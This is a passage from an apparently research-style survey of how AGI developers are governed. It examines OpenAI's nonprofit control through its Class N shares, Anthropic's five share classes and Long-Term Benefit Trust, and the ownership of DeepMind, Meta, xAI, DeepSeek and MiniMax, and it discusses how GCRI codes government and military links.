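The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares, which only it holds, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the holder of these shares has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group and can also remove them. Microsoft therefore could not gain the right to appoint a director by increasing its stake.

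Ordinary shareholders do have one power over the board. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate of incorporation lets them remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though never more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, then at the closing percentages, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take the votes of about nine-tenths of all the other shares. This would require Microsoft's support, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation together had 47 per cent. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

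The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets, amend its governance guidelines, create more Class N shares, alter its rules in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder, or issue new stock that carries a vote on electing directors (except shares issued in acquisitions). The company can dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, but these approval requirements keep it from diluting the Foundation's special powers in the same way.

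The attorneys general negotiated further powers over safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require precautions and halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

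The arrangement could end, because the California agreement lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop either step.

### The argument that the nonprofit is in charge

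Control of a company ordinarily means the power to choose its board, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has that power over OpenAI Group. The Foundation would still choose the board even if a single investor bought all the shares it does not own. Foundations have long controlled large companies in this way. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 77 per cent of the votes, though it owns only about 28 per cent of the capital.

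The Foundation has more power over safety than a controlling shareholder usually has, and its committee has used that power. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and that other releases had slipped because it wanted more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), an otherwise largely critical report, took this testimony as some evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

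Outsiders can enforce these arrangements too. California's agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, for example by keeping company directors who undermine it. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no comparable supervisor.

### The argument that it is a company with a charitable shareholder

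Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, but he was reinstated within days and most of the board's members left.

The stronger evidence is the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if its own directors would be replacing themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that these directors largely defer to Altman, who sits on both boards. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's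 board. By September 2026, weeks before the deadline, it had not named one. It had instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whose companies are OpenAI customers.

If most of these directors are loyal to the company first, the special shares would protect management from large investors such as Microsoft instead of having their intended effect. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit while fending off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk, and noted that founders often use similar shares to entrench themselves.

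The mission-only duty is also narrow, covering only safety and security, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. When the directors decide on prices, advertising, lobbying or fundraising, they balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. AGI is also no longer reserved for the nonprofit, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

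The nonprofit may lack the people to supervise a company of several thousand employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff for this purpose, and it had not appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The nonprofit also has a financial reason to be lenient. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and its warrant pays only if the share price grows very quickly. The campaigners fear this will lead it to favour speed where caution might serve the public better.

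Kolter's testimony weakens Weissman's claim, which he made seven months earlier, but it does not settle the matter. Kolter also said that the company had not resisted the delays, and a company's own safety department might have obtained the same ones. Much better evidence would be a Foundation decision that cost the company a great deal of money over the objections of its managers. No such decision is public. (The pauses in training that OpenAI announced in 2026 came from the company.)

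The argument that OpenAI is an ordinary company gives good reasons to doubt that the Foundation will use its powers, but the Foundation still has them, and later directors could use them without anybody's permission. People call Novo Nordisk a company that a foundation controls, not a foundation, and that description fits OpenAI better than Taylor's does. OpenAI is legally a company controlled by a nonprofit, though how firmly the nonprofit controls it remains largely untested.

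### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in a federal court in California. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donations as the donors intended. All the defendants denied the claims.

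Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss these claims before trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). She found enough evidence to hold a trial but did not decide whether Musk was right. A nine-member jury heard the case in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Its verdict was advisory, as Fortune (2026) explained beforehand, so the judge would make the final decision.

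On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim too late had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, so the jury never answered them. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, describes this sequence and warns against taking the result as a court's approval of OpenAI's commercial turn. The judge adopted the verdict on 20 May. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose by moving from a pure nonprofit to its 2019 structure, or by anything it did afterwards.

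Musk said that he would appeal, but a party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still waiting for a second phase. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's account, which runs to 10 August 2026, reports that she had not granted one and that he had not filed an appeal. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The article describes the Oakland case as closed, but that can be true only of the claims about the charity. In the summer the judge had appointed a mediator for the entire dispute, and OpenAI's counterclaims were going ahead.

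A Texas court will hear a different suit by Musk's companies on 15 March 2027. It concerns competition between chatbots on the iPhone and has no bearing on OpenAI's nonprofit status.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public share sale. It had not decided on timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In November Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference that the company would be ready to go public in 2027, and answered yes when asked whether it could do so that year (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). He did not commit to a date, saying OpenAI would list "when we feel is the right time" (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

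The filing is confidential for now, but OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. Buyers will want to know who chooses the board, and the published version will have to describe each class of share and its rights.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since companies often list with special voting shares. But bankers or large investors may press for a simpler structure, and the Foundation's directors can agree to one. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not done so publicly.

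### How GCRI's rules would code OpenAI

GCRI's data list OpenAI as a nonprofit for 2017 and as both a nonprofit and a private corporation for 2020. Applying the 2020 rules in November 2026 gives the same two codes. OpenAI Group is for-profit and has no publicly traded shares, so it counts as a private corporation. The Foundation has the formal structure of a nonprofit and does not teach, so it counts as a nonprofit. Both codes apply because OpenAI's description of its structure formally recognises the link between the two. The classification is the same even though investors' returns are no longer capped, the nonprofit no longer manages the company directly but has the right to appoint its board, and AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit.

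Coding OpenAI as both a nonprofit and a company is more accurate than choosing one label, provided that the coder also records who appoints the board and who receives the surplus, with the date. Two precedents in the 2020 survey could each support a single label, but they support different ones. The survey classed DeepMind by its listed parent, which would make OpenAI simply a nonprofit. But Google owned DeepMind outright and could take all its profits, whereas roughly three-quarters of OpenAI Group's value belongs to owners other than the nonprofit. The survey also seems to have coded projects with outside partners by whichever institution led the work, which would make OpenAI simply a private company.

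If OpenAI's shares begin trading in 2027 and the Foundation keeps its powers, OpenAI will be coded as both "nonprofit" and "public corporation", a combination that none of the 72 projects had in 2020.

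## What kinds of for-profit company are building AGI?

GCRI's 2020 rules divide for-profit projects into private and public corporations. Anthropic moved from the first group to the second on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, but the next day the same people managed it and the same trust still had the right to choose most of its directors. The label "public corporation" also covers both Microsoft, whose shareholders could vote out the entire board, and Meta, where one man has most of the votes. To tell these companies apart, a surveyor has to ask the same questions about them as about OpenAI, above all who appoints the board and who receives the surplus.

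### Anthropic's five classes of share

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, in 2021. The company publicly filed its plan to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share, three of which carry voting rights but no economic rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
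| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of the total on most matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
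| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N, which gives the OpenAI Foundation its power over the board.)

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes in total, the single Class F share carries *F* votes, where

*F* / (*F* + *A*) = 0.501

so *F* ≈ 1.004*A*. With 10 billion Class A shares in existence, the founders' one share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 11.04 billion. Selling stock therefore cannot dilute their majority. Anthropic warns buyers that they will generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote", a passage that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon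 Musk*, quotes.

The seven members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, have one vote each. They are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who is also often called a founder, is not a member. A majority decides how to vote the Class F share, so the chief executive needs three colleagues to agree with him. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' votes, for and against in the same proportions, which leaves the decision to them. A deadlock could happen only if a member abstained or had left, since seven votes cannot tie.

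Each founder also owns Class A shares and can vote them freely. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of 241 to 245 million shares each on 30 September 2026, counting certain options. These holdings total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly an eighth of the company at the valuation of about $1.1 trillion that the press calculated from the sale price. Without Class F, the founders would have been an influential minority.

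The founders' majority has no expiry date, but it can end if too few of them stay in Founder LLC. Lichtenberg gives the rule as fewer than three of the seven remaining for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that this starts a further period of 450 days, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Founder control could thus last about a year and a half after the group fell below three. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement. If exactly three founders remained, two of them would form a majority and could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes.

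Once Class F shares are gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but only gradually. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

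Each Class A and Class N share in Anthropic carries an equal claim to the surplus. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. These were worth about $70 billion at the sale price. Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Still, most of the surplus belongs to investors and staff, as at other companies.

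### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They use the Class T share to elect four of the seven directors, and can also remove those four. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, dates its board majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

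In October 2026 the trust had four members: its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer on AI, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

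A sufficiently large majority of stockholders has always been able to overrule the trust. Its designers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that this was meant to protect stockholders' interests, and that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the worry that the trust's unpublished terms might leave it with no real power. Fortune (2026) described a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried, who judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

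Under that autumn's listing documents, different people hold the power to override the trust. As Mowshowitz reads the documents, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' shares as voting only on "specified protections". On this reading, neither the founders alone nor public investors can remove the trust's powers.

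### Who governs Anthropic?

The table combines these rules with ordinary Delaware company law, under which directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and both directors and shareholders must approve a merger.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Choosing or removing four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Choosing the other three | Normally the founders' company |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the directors |
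| Merging or selling the company | The directors, then a majority of votes, which the founders' company has |
| Releasing a model or setting its price | Managers, under the directors' supervision |
| Overruling the trust | The founders together with the employees |

People who think the trust makes Anthropic different can point out that founder control is now ordinary, while a body without a financial stake that elects most of the directors is very rare. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. The trustees also seem better placed than the OpenAI Foundation to judge the company from outside, because none of them sits on Anthropic's board, whereas nearly all the Foundation's directors are also directors of OpenAI Group. The founders could not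 sell Anthropic to a buyer whom the trust's four directors opposed, because a sale needs the directors' consent.

The first argument that the founders govern Anthropic is that the trustees have no authority over everyday strategy or management. Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors, and the company has used the exemption to put her on the nominating committee. The four directors whom the trust elects do not have to obey the trustees and, like the directors of any public benefit corporation, must also weigh shareholders' interests.

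A dispute would test both views. If the trustees came to think that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023). They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would. The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to prevent this, because it does not count in electing those four directors. They would have to win over the employees and overrule the trust, or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

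The employees would therefore probably decide the outcome. Many joined because of the company's concern with safety and might side with the trustees. They also hold stock, and a public fight over the chief executive would hurt its price. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. No dispute of this kind has become public, so nobody knows how the trustees would behave. On the evidence so far, the founders govern Anthropic, and the trust holds a strong reserve power that it has not visibly used against them. A survey should record that the trust has power over the board and the founders control nearly everything else, rather than code the company simply as "founder-controlled" or "trust-controlled".

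### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. The main sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed with 1.127 billion Class A shares, including the extra 147 million that the banks had an option to buy. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought about $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026).

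The preparations for the sale changed who controls Anthropic more than the sale did. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts that Anthropic sent to the regulator, reports that the first contained no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added one, Class F, and Anthropic arranged to issue it just before the sale so that the founders would already have their majority when trading opened. Outside investors therefore faced a second barrier to control, which the founders had proposed while the company was still private.

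The company's description of its aim also changed. The October wording did not specify who would benefit. Three weeks later, the text at the foot of the page on which Anthropic (2026) announced the price described the mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is nearly the wording of its corporate charter. The strict coder Ada, who had to leave Anthropic's aim unspecified in October, could now code it as humanitarian, although there is no sign that the company's purpose had changed.

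### Laboratories inside listed groups

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Microsoft's superintelligence team each belong to a listed company and have no outside shareholders of their own. Each is led by an employee whom the parent company's management can overrule. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

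The parent companies differ in who can replace their management. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta have both issued shares that carry ten votes each, and their founders hold most of them. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of Meta's while owning about 13 per cent of its stock. Zuckerberg can therefore choose Meta's board by himself. Investors have begun to contest the arrangement. Legal 500 reports that a reorganisation of Meta's shares, intended to preserve his control, was challenged in Delaware's Court of Chancery in the week that Anthropic filed.

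Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and no shareholder comes near a majority. Investors could in principle elect new directors, who could dismiss Mustafa Suleyman or close his team. In practice, large investment funds rarely vote out a board that is making them money. Even so, Microsoft's management has to keep its investors content in a way that Zuckerberg does not.

The parent companies also own shares in their laboratories' rivals. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI Group, bought Anthropic stock when that company listed. At the listing price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google's Class N shares give it no say in how Anthropic behaves, so the two remain separate projects, but Alphabet's shareholders would gain something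 if Anthropic overtook Google DeepMind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity, at least among the owners, though the researchers and managers who decide how much care to take may feel differently about losing.

### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI shows how quickly a company's legal form can change when one person controls it. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. No public authority had to approve xAI's change, whereas OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to oppose its reorganisation, because a charity controlled it.

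Delaware law has the same weakness as Nevada's. Since 2020 it has let a PBC drop its status if the directors propose it and an ordinary majority of votes approves, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors are a majority of the board that would have to propose the change, and the change would then need the founders' votes. At a company where one owner controls both the board and the votes, that owner can drop the status at any time.

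In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, and in June SpaceX raised $75 billion in its stock market listing. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treats xAI as a division of SpaceX. Under GCRI's rules the project has changed from a private corporation to a public one, although investors can buy xAI only as part of SpaceX, together with its rocket and satellite businesses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's in the same year, which spread it among seven founders.

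### Privately held laboratories

Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and both companies have raised billions of dollars without going public. When Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence was founded in June 2024, it promised that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product on sale. Its owners have been patient so far, but no public document requires them to remain so. The company has not described itself as a public benefit corporation, and it does not publish who elects its directors.

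Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to press reports that year, her vote on the board counts for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. Her fellow founders reportedly hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares and have authorised her to cast those votes. If these reports are right, she has more formal power over her company than Dario Amodei has over Anthropic, which is also a PBC. A company's PBC status therefore shows what its directors must consider, but not how many people control its decisions.

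Her formal power did not keep her team together, however. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Such departures may matter more to a small private laboratory than anything a shareholder could do, because its main asset is a few dozen researchers.

Press reports about for-profit AGI companies usually describe a single moment, often a fundraising round, so a surveyor should give the report's date and not assume that the terms it describes still hold.

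### Chinese companies

The ownership of some private firms is easier to trace in China than in the United States, because a public database lists registered companies' shareholders. DeepSeek, a limited liability company in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that Liang Wenfeng had founded with university friends. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research. According to company records that the press examined in early 2025, Liang controlled about 84 per cent of DeepSeek through other entities. He did not need special shares because he owned most of the ordinary ones. Any later sale to outside investors would reduce his percentage.

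An owner with this much control can set aims that would be hard to defend to a fund expecting its money back in seven years. Liang could put curiosity first, and DeepSeek gave its main models away. He could also change course without asking anyone who has a financial reason to object.

Two of DeepSeek's competitors have sold shares to the public. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University that now calls itself Z.ai abroad, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, followed the next day. Both say they are working towards AGI. They listed before OpenAI or Anthropic, which made them the first companies devoted mainly to large language models to publish their accounts.

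MiniMax's founders kept shares with extra votes, as Zuckerberg did, but Hong Kong's exchange restricts such shares. Each may carry at most ten votes, only directors may hold them, and the extra votes lapse when the holder dies, leaves the board or sells. Every share has one vote on some questions, including the election of independent directors and changes to the company's constitution. Nasdaq has no comparable rule on when extra votes end, so Anthropic could write its own rule about three founders and 90 days. Two companies classified as "founder-controlled, publicly traded" can therefore give their founders quite different amounts of power.

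Alibaba's partnership is the closest precedent for Anthropic's trust. The partners, who are senior managers, have the right to nominate a majority of the board, however few shares they own. Hong Kong's exchange would not accept this in 2013, so Alibaba listed in New York the following year, and Hong Kong admitted it only in 2019. The partners are insiders who must hold Alibaba stock, whereas Anthropic's trustees are outsiders who are meant to have no financial interest. Such a right over the board can protect managers from investors or protect a public purpose from both, depending on who holds it. Alibaba's shareholders own stock in a Cayman Islands company, which controls some of the Chinese businesses by contract because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in those industries.

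### What a stock listing does and does not change

The most dependable effect of a stock-market listing is that outsiders learn more about the company. In its filings, Anthropic disclosed revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, and commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The filing process also restrains boasting. Legal 500's comparison of the drafts shows that Anthropic deleted a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and replaced a forward-looking measure of revenue per employee with one based on past figures. The comparison attributes these edits to the regulator's staff, although their letters were not yet public. A listing reveals less about a laboratory inside a larger group, because the parent reports on its business as a whole and can leave the laboratory's own costs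 and plans largely undisclosed.

A listing also makes a public benefit slightly easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue over how a private PBC's directors balance its interests must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed PBC, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation, 2 per cent would have cost about $22 billion. After the listing, about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, would be enough. Courts still defer to directors in most cases, so a suit remains unlikely to succeed.

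Anthropic's staff could also sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Employees who can sell have less reason to stay for the money, and they can see how each controversy affects the share price. Because they may one day have to choose between the founders and the trust, their ability to sell could matter more than the arrival of public shareholders.

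Listing a company on the stock market does not give the public control over it. Public investors in Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta got a share of the profits but very little influence. According to Reuters' account of Anthropic's plans, Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the same issue. Shareholders had been able to raise it at every annual meeting but could not win. A company also does not have to list because its rivals have. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027, partly because of growing doubts about the safety of AI models.

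The last table gives the position of eight developers. The dates differ because listed companies publish their arrangements regularly and private ones seldom do.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Are shares traded? | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' company decides the other three | Yes, on Nasdaq | 20 November 2026 |
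| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a for-profit company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's are | 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unit of Meta, a for-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes | Meta's are | 2025 |
| Microsoft's superintelligence team | Unit of Microsoft, a for-profit company | All shareholders, with one vote per share | Microsoft's are | November 2025 |
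| xAI | Division of SpaceX, a for-profit company; a benefit corporation until 2024 | Elon Musk | SpaceX's are, since June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Mira Murati, according to press reports | No | July 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited liability company | Liang Wenfeng, with about 84 per cent | No | Early 2025 |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands company | Its founders, through shares with extra votes, except in electing independent directors | Yes, in Hong Kong | January 2026 |

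## When is an AGI project governmental?

A government can be involved in an AGI project without running it. It may place the project in one of its bodies, own the company that runs it, pay for the research, decide what the researchers work on, or buy the results. Newspapers call all of these "state-backed", though each gives the state a different power over the project.

| Link to the state | Question to ask | Example |
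|---|---|---|
| The project sits inside it | Do the staff work for a ministry, an agency or a state research body? | The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| The state owns it | Does the state hold most of the votes in the company that runs it? | HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025 to build AI systems |
| The state funds it | Does public money pay for the research? | The Human Brain Project, which the European Commission backed |
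| The state directs it | Do officials choose its leaders or its programme? | Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where a contractor employs the staff and the Department of Energy sets the programme |
| The state buys from it | Is a public body a customer? | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 |

(HUMAIN and Argonne do not present themselves as AGI projects, but they show their links to the state clearly.)

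Direction is the hardest link to see, because a state can direct a company it neither owns nor funds. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before any others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the law mainly sets the order in which companies must serve their customers, which falls well short of running them. China has used small shareholdings. In 2021 a state entity took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. ByteDance, which has a team working towards AGI, is still a private company by ordinary tests of ownership.

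### What GCRI left out of "government"

GCRI counted only projects that sit inside a government, so it found only three in 2020: two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and FLOWERS, which was partly academic. Fitzgerald and colleagues conceded that this count understated government involvement. Governments also funded Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project for medicine, Baidu for economic development, and Cyc and Soar for military technology.

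The omission affects one of the survey's main conclusions. The survey took the absence of large government projects as a sign that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, and inferred that governments might matter more as regulators of private projects than as developers. But two of the four largest projects on its list, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were largely publicly funded, so counting funding as well as location would have shown governments paying for some of the biggest efforts in the field. The conclusion about strategic advantage still holds fairly well, since both projects were trying to simulate brains and the European Union's terms confined the Human Brain Project to civil purposes. The inference that governments might matter more as regulators looks weaker.

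Whether a country's projects look mainly governmental also depends on which links to the state are counted. In *Artificial Prometheans*, a bachelor's thesis that used Baum's 2017 list, Menchaca (2020) concluded that China's AGI projects were mainly government-run, while most American ones belonged to universities and companies. GCRI's own coding doesn't support the claim about China. Of the five projects led from China in 2020, two were governmental, and the others appear to be those of Baidu and Tencent and the GitHub project He4o. Menchaca attributes his finding to the Communist Party's wish to influence AGI projects directly. That may be true of Baidu and Tencent, but a survey of where projects are housed cannot show who directs them.

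### Military connections

GCRI recorded military links separately and defined them broadly. A project had a military link if it was based in a military organisation, received military funding or collaborated with a military in any other way, even on work unrelated to AGI. By this definition, nine of the 72 projects active in 2020 had military links, compared with ten of the 70 active in 2017.

Most of the nine projects were American and academic, with grants from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Office of Naval Research. These grants mainly paid for basic science. Cyc and Soar came closer to practical military work. SoarTech, the company attached to Soar, heavily advertised its military applications, but Fitzgerald and colleagues judged them to be largely tactical, improving what an army already does. The two Chinese government projects joined the list after 2017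 because they had collaborated with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

Three projects are no longer on the list because they had stopped. One of them, DSO-CA, was a cognitive architecture at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. It was the clearest case of an AGI project inside a defence body, and it ended when its leader left.

The researchers found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they were cautious about how much this proved. They could confirm the absence of military links for only two projects, the Human Brain Project and AERA, an Icelandic project that openly rejects such links. Another 61 projects were undetermined. Most of these probably had no military links, but an armed force seeking a decisive advantage from AGI would be unlikely to disclose it.

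In 2020, a researcher surveying AGI projects could reasonably treat military connections as rare. Since the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, the "military" label has been much less useful, because it would now apply to most of the leading American developers if any connection counted. A new survey would need to distinguish research grants, purchases of finished models, and work on weapons or intelligence.

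### The rule in official statistics

Statisticians were deciding which research organisations count as governmental long before anyone surveyed AGI projects. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (current edition 2015), a guide for national statistical offices on measuring research and development, sorts organisations into five sectors: business enterprise, government, higher education, private nonprofit and the rest of the world.

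A surveyor can apply the main rules in four steps:

1. If the organisation provides formal university-level teaching, or is a research institute that such an organisation controls, it belongs to higher education, whoever pays for it.
2. If it sells its output at prices that significantly affect how much people buy, it belongs to business enterprise, even if the state owns every share.
3. If it is part of the state, or is a nonprofit that the state controls, it belongs to government.
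4. If it is a nonprofit that the state does not control, it normally belongs to the private nonprofit sector.

The third step differs most from GCRI's approach. GCRI asks whether an organisation has the formal structure of a nonprofit, so a ministry could make a new laboratory count as one simply by registering it that way. The manual's test is who can determine the organisation's general policy or programme. For example, Singapore turned DSO National Laboratories into a not-for-profit company in 1997, but it still does defence research for the state, so the manual's rules place it in government. GCRI's researchers evidently also classed it as governmental, since their count of government projects fell by one when DSO-CA ended, but a strict reading of their own rules would have made it a nonprofit.

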